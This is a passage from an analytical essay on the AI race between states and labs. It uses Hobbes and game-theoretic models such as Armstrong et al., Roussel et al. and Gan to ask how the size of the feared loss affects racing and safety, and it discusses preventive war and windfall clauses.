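Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even a superintelligence could reliably disarm a nuclear power, because states could use countermeasures that it would struggle to overcome. They add that AI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some ways. But they don't think anyone can settle the question in advance, and they compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their warning against confidence on either side is fair, but it gives a government no particular reason to expect the worst.

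Even a superintelligent AI's designs would take time to manufacture. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by spreading a new technology through their whole economy, over decades, than by inventing it first. On his account, the United States overtook its rivals before the First World War partly because its manufacturers adopted machine tools widely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply similar work by Ding and Allan Dafoe to AI and war. Military strength depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed slowly, so a better model may not quickly produce a better army.

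Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the idea that the race has a finishing line. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. People who favour racing often write as if a state that reached some level would defeat any state at the level below. It is at least as plausible that a state at level 30 would defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case being first would matter much less than being far ahead.

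Nobody is far ahead at present, since China lags by only about seven months on average. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that speed, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison depends on a gap of 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which would require a lead of two or three years. A faster explosion of AI research would shorten the required lead, but the leader would still need time to build something with its discoveries.

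A follower can shorten the gap by theft or by training its own model on the answers of the leader's model. Security researchers use a five-level scale, on which only level five would protect a model against the best-equipped states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Spies in the Manhattan Project similarly helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In those four years, the Soviet Union kept its independence and tightened its control over Eastern Europe. Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States had few bombs at the time, and that superintelligence would be useful for far more than bombing.

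*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven difficulties that an American government project would have to overcome. It would need to stay ahead of other countries, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, avoid war, and get past any limits in hardware or software. It would also need to keep control of its own AI, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent an authoritarian takeover at home. If it had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each difficulty, it would overcome all seven about 21% of the time. These low odds are little comfort to a state that has fallen behind, because some of the failures would not help it. For example, an American project that ended in dictatorship could still dominate China.

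A decisive advantage is therefore possible but hard to get, and a lead of a few months is unlikely to provide one unless progress becomes much faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. If the winner lacked such an advantage, the United States or China could lose the race and still keep its army, nuclear weapons and laws, though it would lose influence, customers and perhaps allies.

### A reason to attack first

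A state that expects to lose everything later may prefer to fight now. Katzke and Futerman use this to criticise the case for an American race to superintelligence. They grant its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, the United States cannot let China win, but China and Russia have the same reason to stop the United States. That gives them a reason to attack the American project before it is finished, because no threat would deter the winner afterwards.

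The attacker could stop short of all-out nuclear war, which would be as bad for it as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think it might target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would limit its response. They cite a war game about AI in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

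The United States would find it hard to race without provoking an attack. Rivals who did not realise what superintelligence could do would not attack, but they would not be racing either, so the United States would have no need to hurry. A project of this size would be hard to hide, because other states could watch its electricity use, supplies and researchers. Rivals might also hold back if they thought they could win, but only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because rivals who could not steal the model would have more reason to bomb the data centre.

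The argument works best against someone who is sure of both assumptions. Doubt about them weakens the reason to attack more than it weakens the reason to race, because attacking a nuclear power could kill millions of people, whereas building a data centre only means spending money. A state that thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely but possible may well race without attacking.

A state's decision to attack also depends on what it would keep if it lost the race. Suppose it thinks its rival has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and it counts that outcome as a loss of 100. An attack with a 60% chance of preventing that outcome has an expected benefit of 30. But the attack might start a nuclear war, a loss of 300, so it makes sense only if the chance of such a war is below 10%. If the state would lose only markets and influence by falling behind, a loss of 10, the chance of nuclear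 war would have to be below 1%. A leading state that could convince its rivals that they would keep their territory and governments would therefore be safer from attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think war is particularly likely if the leading state cannot credibly promise this.

Hobbes describes such attacks in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, where he says that cities and kingdoms, for their own security, try to weaken their neighbours "by open force, and secret arts", and that they do so justly when they have no other protection. Historians use the term "preventive war" for an attack on a rival that the attacker expects to become more dangerous. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this reason, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it.

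Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still only a theory, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's whole programme might be impossible. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over computing that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if everybody could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

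Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. This would restore something like Hobbes's equality, since even a state that was far behind might be able to wreck the leader's data centre. But Barnett and Scher point out that the arrangement is stable only if states can monitor and damage one another's projects. If security improves enough to keep hackers out, missiles will be the only way left to do that damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI also advances through better algorithms, which bombing can't destroy, so the arrangement would probably slow the race for a while without ending it.

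Katzke and Futerman argue that a better option is an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections so each side can check on the other. Both sides would prefer this to a race if they took the danger of war seriously, and each would hold back if it believed the other was doing the same. A leader who mainly feared for his own life might be harder to convince, because he could lose power at home even under a treaty, just as he could lose it to a foreign army.

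### Small and middle powers

Most states cannot win this race, and most have already fallen behind. Ferguson (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Europe really has only one AI company, Mistral, and that its most advanced model ranked 114th on one list of models. He doubts that the European Union's AI regulation will have much effect under these conditions. If he is right, Europe has already lost some bargaining power, but the survival of France and Germany is not in doubt.

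A country that doesn't build frontier models can buy AI from a leader or use free models that are a few months old. If Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, a country that uses foreign AI well could become richer than one that builds its own and uses it badly. Its main risk is that another government can switch off something its army or courts need, a dependence Hobbes would have worried about. It can reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers or running open models on its own computers. Some small countries also make things the leaders need. The Netherlands, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives its government more influence over AI than its army could.

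If the United States won, its allies might have to follow American policy more closely than before. They would lose autonomy, but they have lived with some limits on it since 1945. A country that had expected American protection would be worse off if China won, and China's friends would be worse off if the United States did. Such countries may care more about which side wins than about how far behind they are.

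Taiwan is in more danger than most states. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, China claims it, and the United States does not want China to control it. It resembles the buffer states in Fazal's study, which died because two rivals each feared that the other would take them. Its chips give the United States a reason to defend it, but they also give China more to gain from taking it or from cutting off US access to its factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. If they are right, Taiwan could be the first state to die because of the race, even though it never tried to win it.

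Russia has little chance of building the best AI, and much of its remaining power depends on its nuclear weapons. If a new technology made those weapons useless, Russia would lose more than almost any other country. It therefore has less reason than China to race and more reason to use sabotage or make its weapons harder to disable. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker nuclear states that are losing ground may want to automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which was designed to help it retaliate even if a first strike had killed its leaders. Automation can protect a state against a decisive first strike, but it also raises the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

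## How the size of the feared loss changes the race

Most companies and states still have something left after a rival overtakes them. The loser's payoff is what an actor still has after a rival wins, provided no catastrophe occurs. The closer it is to nothing, the more falling behind is like death rather than a disappointment. Several researchers have built mathematical models of the AI race in which one can change this payoff alone. Their numbers are mostly invented, so we can't use the models to estimate how dangerous the real race is, but we can use them to study how the danger changes when the loser is left with more.

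### When losing is as bad as dying

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

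A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, though a team with a lot to lose can have a high *e* without hating anyone. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins. An *e* of 1 is closest to Hobbes's natural condition, because a rival's success is then exactly as bad as a disaster, so losing the race is as bad as dying in it.

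In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the team gains *se* × ε/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost, which gives

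*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams and a μ of 0.5, the safety level is 0.25/*e*, so the risk of disaster is 75% when *e* is 1, 50% when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.25. The danger disappears once the loser keeps three quarters of what it would have had by winning, even though both teams still prefer to win.

When *e* is 1, the race also leaves the teams worse off. Each has an expected payoff of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both were completely careful. Neither cares how careful the other is, because a team that loses gets nothing whether or not its rival's AI works.

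Armstrong and colleagues mention that *e* could be above 1 if teams hated each other so much that they would rather see a disaster than a rival's win, but they leave this case out. An *e* above 1 would describe the men in Hobbes who prefer death to reproach.

The teams behave differently if they know one another's capabilities. If the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ and the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gives up if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

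In this version, the leader takes risks because of what the second team stands to lose. A leader who would be happy to go slowly has to hurry if the second team is desperate. This is close to Hobbes's argument about diffidence. It also means that making defeat less painful for the second team lets the leader take fewer risks, even if the leader never expects to lose.

The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams with a μ of 0.5.

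| Enmity | What the loser keeps | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | half the value of winning | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | three quarters | 0% | 42% |

Knowing each other's progress makes the race more dangerous here because the teams sometimes discover that they are nearly level, and then neither can be careful without risking a loss.

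Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach such an equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment similarly tended to follow a rival's unsafe move. The percentages depend heavily on μ, which measures how much capability varies between teams relative to how much speed they can gain by taking risks. Nobody knows its real value. In this model, the fear of losing leads teams to cut safety only if doing so substantially improves their chance of winning. If μ were 2 instead of 0.5, two teams that knew nothing about their capabilities would choose complete safety even with an *e* of 1.

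### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this certainty with a probability, in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Its parameter *m*, the decisiveness of the race, sets how strongly a lead affects a state's chance of winning. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever its lead. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

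Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from cutting corners on safety when a small lead decides the winner. The effect can be large. Applying their formula to the two-team example, with an *m* of 5 and no knowledge of capabilities, lowers the risk from 75% to about 51% if losing is as bad as dying, and from 50% to about 2% if the loser keeps half the value of winning.

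A race is decisive to the extent that a lead determines who wins, and winner-take-all if the losers get nothing. A lottery with a single prize is winner-take-all but not at all decisive, because no amount of effort helps. A race between two developers could be very decisive and still leave the loser with a good business. The danger is greatest when a race is both, and a government or company could reduce it by making the race less decisive or by leaving more for the losers.

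Decisiveness is probably the harder of the two to change, because it depends on the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, so researchers know what to do. They expect it to be low when researchers have to search among many ideas for one that works. If so, a race to train larger versions of today's models would be more decisive than a race to find a missing insight.

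Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race in which states know each other's capabilities is more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own, but only when the race is very decisive. This knowledge can reduce competition, because states may discover that their capabilities are far apart and then compete less.

The effect of a gap on the danger may also depend on how much the states have to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap made a race safer when enmity was low and more dangerous when it was high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports that, in another model of states, a laggard whose rival is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it has caught up with the leader. These results conflict with Armstrong's model, where a wider gap always lets the leader be more careful. They better explain the behavior of a state that is far behind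 and thinks defeat would destroy it.

### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

On Armstrong's scale, a disaster that kills everyone is as bad as losing to a bitter enemy, and nothing can be worse. Most people would probably consider the disaster much worse than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, therefore counts the harm from the disaster separately.

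In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets as much as the winner if *W* is 0 and nothing if it is 1. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, and *C* can exceed 1, so a catastrophe can do more harm than victory does good. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state causes no catastrophe but moves more slowly.

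The appendix gives formulas for how large *C* must be before a state prefers to pause. In a winner-take-all race between two equally capable states, with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82% but accepts a 12% chance of catastrophe (15% of 82%). The gain of 32 percentage points outweighs the danger unless *C* is at least about 1.6.

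A state whose rival is already racing has even less reason to pause. If it races too, it has a 50% chance of winning, and both states face a 15% risk of catastrophe. If it pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18%, but the risk falls only to 12%, because the other state will probably win and may cause a catastrophe. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if *C* is at least about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" according to what the states do. In Preemption, both race because each fears being overtaken more than it fears the catastrophe. In the example, this happens when *C* is below 1.6. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in Trust, where each does what it expects the other to do. When *C* is above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

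The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When *C* is below 1.4, both race, although the leader would pause if the laggard did.

Making defeat less painful lowers both of the values that *C* must reach. The table shows them for two equally capable states.

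| Winner's advantage | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the loser keeps nothing) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | never | 2.0 |

If *W* is 0.3, each state would rather pause than race when its rival pauses, even if a catastrophe is no worse than total defeat. But when its rival races, it will race too unless *C* is above 2. Reducing the loser's fear can therefore turn a race that nobody can stop into one that both states would stop if each trusted the other to pause.

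The main difficulty is choosing a realistic *C*. Someone who thought human extinction was 100 times as bad as geopolitical supremacy was good would pause in every case above, even when behind in the race. On these figures, a state whose rival has paused will race only if its leaders think a catastrophe is at most a few times as bad as winning is good. Few politicians would admit to weighing the two that way, so if they race anyway, the model probably omits something about how they decide.

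A likely explanation is that a state does not make decisions as one person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the United States, where the party in power faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer policies that help it in the short run. A president might lose office because a rival country had announced a better model, even if the president's own country had lost very little. The winner's advantage would then be close to 1 for the president and perhaps 0.3 for everyone else.

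Roussel and colleagues also define a pause rather oddly. If both states pause, one still wins and the other gets 1 − *W*, so a mutual pause is really a slow and careful race. A real ban on superintelligence would have no winner while it lasted, so neither state would have to fear coming second. States might accept such a ban even where the model predicts a race, provided each could check that the other was complying.

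### What a losing lab keeps

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies. In the paper, three labs go through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A lab that uses more gets through the period sooner but has less time for the safety research that makes every later stage less dangerous.

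A lab's payoff is

chance of survival × discount for delay × (prize × chance of winning + *B*).

The first term is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out all three. The second reflects the usual assumption that money is worth more now than later. *B* is what a lab keeps even if it loses. In Gan's main example the prize is worth three times *B*, so the winner ends up with 4*B* and each loser with *B*. That corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 in Armstrong's model.

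A larger *B* makes losing the race less painful and gives each lab more to lose in a catastrophe.

To see how fast the labs go, consider what one of them gains by arriving a month before the other two. Its chance of winning rises from 33.3% to about 35%. That is worth about 0.05*B*, and its expected value is 2*B*, so it gains 2.5%. Arriving a month earlier is also worth 0.25% because of the discount, which makes 2.75% in all. But the lab accounts for only a third of the industry's danger. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the danger would fall by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, when all three labs waited. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, on which a 75% chance of catastrophe is about 1.39 and 8.3% is 0.083.)

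Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. For any number of labs it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could have at the end. With three labs, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the hurdle has three parts. Discounting contributes 0.25% a month. Another 0.50% arises because each lab ignores two thirds of the danger its speed creates, and the remaining 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

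A common rule that bound all three labs would have a hurdle of only 0.25%. If everybody waits a month, nobody's chance of winning changes, so the labs lose only the discount. In Gan's main example, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that is best for the labs as a group, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Even this rule is based only on what the labs would lose, so outsiders might well want them to go slower still.

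Multiplying out Gan's formula shows why a lab is unlikely to slow down by itself. Each racing lab has an expected payoff of about 0.5*B*. If all three followed the common rule, each would have about 1.6*B*. If only one lab slowed to that pace, the risk to everyone would drop from 75% to 57%, but that lab's payoff would fall to about 0.4*B*, while each rival's would rise to about 1.0*B*.

Changing what a loser keeps has a large effect. The next table leaves the prize and κ alone and changes only *B*.

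| What a loser ends up with, compared with the winner | Racing hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 12.0% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| One quarter (main example) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| One half | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |

This is only an illustration, because Gan did not measure how much real labs feared losing. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and chooses κ so that the model produces this result. This determines only the product of κ and π. If losers really kept half as much as the winner, Gan would have fitted a κ twice as large and found the labs racing just as fast. The table therefore shows what would happen if losing became more or less painful from now on, assuming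 the main example describes the present correctly.

Gan's headline claim is that removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. This doesn't show that the fear of losing causes nearly all of the danger, because the contest's share depends on the order of the changes. If each lab is first made to count all of the danger that its own research creates, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Neither order is the correct one. The contest and the labs' disregard for one another's safety multiply each other's effects, so it makes little sense to divide the danger between them. Gan reports the contest's share under both orders, and an average of 65%.

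These shares fall if AI is less dangerous. When racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second. When the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because discounting and the labs' disregard for one another would already make them race faster than that. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at only 5% to 10%, though those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. If the risk is that low even at full speed, making defeat less painful would do little to slow the labs down.

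Gan also considers the accord on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord lets each lab choose its own speed and doesn't change what a losing lab keeps. Gan calculates that if it led every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of a twentieth, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, which is partly why the chance would not fall further.

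### Sharing the winnings

A winner could raise the loser's payoff by giving away part of what it wins. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong's model.

The winner's required donations can make losing less painful for companies that approve of how the money is spent, even though they receive none of it. Bova and colleagues measure disapproval of the donations as "donation enmity", which is 0 if a company values them as much as its own profits and 1 if it considers them as bad as a disaster.

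In the two-team example where losing is as bad as dying, suppose the teams pledge half of their winnings to causes with a donation enmity of 0.4. The winner's reward falls from 1 to 0.8, because it values the donated half at only 0.3. The loser's payoff rises from 0 to 0.3. The gap is now 62.5% of the winner's reward, so the teams behave as they would with an enmity of 0.625. The risk of disaster falls from 75% to 60%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.22, so both benefit from the pledge even though it reduces the winner's reward by a fifth.

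If both companies pledge everything, winning and losing are worth the same, so neither has any reason to cut corners. Each can count on 0.6. They would still prefer this clause to the original race as long as they considered the donations less than 87.5% as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues find that, in general, companies have more reason to join a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous. This is encouraging because that is when the clause would do the most good.

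A similar rule would work in Gan's model. If the winner had to divide half of its prize equally among all three labs, each loser would get half as much as the winner. The racing hurdle would be the same 4.5% as in the last row of the table above, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a simpler version of this trade-off. The follower has a market share *S*, the leader has the rest, and in a strict winner-take-all race *S* is close to zero. If *S* rose from 0 to 0.3, the difference between their shares would shrink from 1 to 0.4.

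The models differ on how much sharing the prize would reduce the risk. In Armstrong's model without knowledge of capabilities, the risk disappears once the loser keeps enough. In Roussel's model, both states pause if winning brings no advantage. In Gan's main example, though, even labs with no prize to compete for would run a 12% risk of catastrophe, twice the risk under the common rule, because each still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Gan's model may fit real companies better, since they have reasons to hurry besides beating one another. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately, because nobody could then get ahead and each lab's research would move all of them closer to the danger. But real companies would be tempted to publish late or keep their best work private, and foreign rivals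 could read what they published.

All of these calculations assume a fixed number of competitors, but more companies might enter if losing became comfortable. Armstrong's formula for safety multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving enmity would not improve safety if it also doubled the number of teams. In Gan's model, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. A sharing rule would therefore be safer if only labs already at the frontier could benefit from it, though newcomers and competition authorities would have reason to object.

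The winner also has to keep its promise. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should apply only if every competitor signs it, so that nobody gives money away while the others keep theirs. They also show that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause during the race, after learning who is ahead. But the winner might still not pay once the race is over, because the others have already done their part by being careful and the winner would be richer if it broke its word. Hobbes says in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that someone who performs his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will perform his, unless both fear some power that can compel them.

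For companies, that power is a court, which could probably enforce a windfall clause against a winner that was merely very rich. Bova and colleagues note that a company with an enormous windfall might become strong enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break any promise it had made. The clause is therefore least reliable when losing the race would be most dangerous.

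States have no court of this kind, and they may fear losing something other than money. A government that expects a rival to disarm it would gain little from a share of the rival's profits. It would need to believe that it could keep its territory and its regime, and the winner could make this more credible by leaving the loser's nuclear weapons and command systems alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing technology, and merging rival teams into joint projects. Members of a joint project share control before anyone has won, so they don't have to rely on the winner's generosity afterwards.

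Treating a company as a single person creates another weakness in sharing money. Inflection's engineers benefited from its defeat, so their enmity might have been close to 0. A founder who believed that only he could build AI safely might have an enmity close to 1, and a windfall clause would lower it only if he trusted whoever won. If he sets the company's pace, compensating everyone else will not slow it down much. Offering him a seat on the winner's safety board or a right to inspect its models might work better, since that would preserve some of what he fears losing.

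## How beliefs about the stakes form and go wrong

Models of the AI race need a figure for how much each competitor would lose. Real companies and governments don't know this figure, so they act on their beliefs about it. A founder who wrongly thinks losing is fatal will cut the same corners as one who is right. Hobbes expected people to act on their own estimates of danger, and thought nobody in the state of nature had the authority to overrule them.

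### Each man his own judge

In chapter 1 of *De Cive*, Hobbes argues that a man who has a right to preserve himself must also have a right to the means to do it. Somebody then has to decide which means are necessary. Suppose a man is fortifying his house, and a neighbour tells him that he is in no danger and should stop. The two are equals, so the man can judge in turn whether following this advice would keep him alive. In Part I of *Leviathan*, Hobbes likewise leaves the decision to each man's "own Judgement, and Reason".

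If this carries over to AI, a sincere belief that losing is fatal is enough to produce Hobbesian conduct. A man who wrongly thinks his neighbour is planning to kill him may attack first. If the attack fails, the neighbour has a good reason to fear him.

Hobbes also thought that such a belief could excuse the attack, provided it was sincere. In a note to *De Cive*, he says that a man can break the law of nature if he claims that something is necessary to his preservation but does not "confidently believe" it. In chapter 3, he adds that in the state of nature we should judge an action by the conscience of the person who did it. A man can even do wrong by obeying the law of nature, if he thinks he is breaking it.

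An honest mistake may excuse the attacker, but it does not oblige the victim to put up with the attack, because he has the same right to defend himself as anyone else. Hobbes also condemns drunkenness, arguing that a man who knowingly weakens his reason makes himself unable to follow the laws of nature. He does not discuss people who avoid inconvenient evidence, but a government that would rather not know whether its rival is racing seems open to much the same criticism.

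The excuse is weaker still for people who have a government. In chapter 27 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a man who kills an attacker to save his own life commits no crime. But if he kills someone because threats lead him to expect that the person will someday kill him, it is a crime, since he had time to ask the sovereign for protection. An American AI company that expects a rival to ruin it also has time to ask for rules that would bind both companies. A state has no government above it to ask, so it can use Hobbes's excuse more easily than a company can.

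Many people would reject it even for states. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Many of the officials involved probably believed in the weapons. Their belief helps explain the invasion but does little to justify it to the Iraqis who suffered from it. Similarly, most of the people an AI disaster would hurt are not competing with anyone, and a developer's honest fear of its rivals gives them no reason to accept the danger.

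### What the competitors say they would lose

Executives who explain their spending on AI usually describe the risk as losing money or position. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. One reason he gave was that Google could find other uses for any extra computing capacity. That suggests Google would lose little by overspending, but it does not imply that underspending would threaten the company's survival.

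Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence arrived would be worse. A company that can afford a mistake of that size is not usually close to bankruptcy, so his fear is of missing enormous profits and losing rank.

Nadella came closer to a fear of death in the same month, when he told Microsoft's employees that the fate of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) haunted him. DEC had been the second-largest American computer maker, but it was slow to take personal computers seriously, and it disappeared. It still left a good deal behind. Compaq bought it in 1998 for more than $9 billion, and some of its engineers had already gone to Microsoft, where they helped build Windows NT. Nadella mentioned these engineers himself. So even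 the example that frightens him looks rather like the case of Inflection, whose staff Microsoft also hired.

In November 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the government should not rescue OpenAI if it failed, because others would carry on the work and serve its customers. He was responding to a controversy over whether OpenAI wanted the government to guarantee its debts, so he had a reason to play down the damage a failure would do. But if he was right, OpenAI's survival matters mainly to its owners and employees.

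Politicians are more likely to describe the stakes as a matter of survival. When the journalist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance in May 2025 whether the United States might pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too and Americans could then end up as slaves to Chinese-controlled AI. Hobbes would have taken this seriously as a fear of conquest. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is harder to classify, because he did not say what the loser would lose. Rendall and colleagues quote him as insisting that the United States is leading China "and all others", which is a claim about rank.

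Public statements are poor evidence of private beliefs, so outsiders can't easily apply Hobbes's condition of sincerity. But the statements do show that people use "losing" to mean earning a smaller profit, being bought by Compaq, or coming under foreign rule. A listener who doesn't ask which is meant may come to think that Google's market position matters as much as the country's independence.

### Who gains from the claim

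According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

In chapter 3 of *De Cive*, Hobbes says that no one should judge a dispute if he hopes for profit or glory from either side's victory. This rule would disqualify many of the people who advise Washington about the AI race. In 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America "must win the AI war". His company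 had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

Companies can also use the same argument to stop a law. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them the backing of their own government and possibly others.

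People appeal to the goal of beating China in AI to support opposite policies. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both could be sincere, but a politician who has decided to beat China still has to work out whether selling it chips would help.

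The claim may still be true even if the people making it benefit from it, so it has to be checked against what China is doing. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably require. Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

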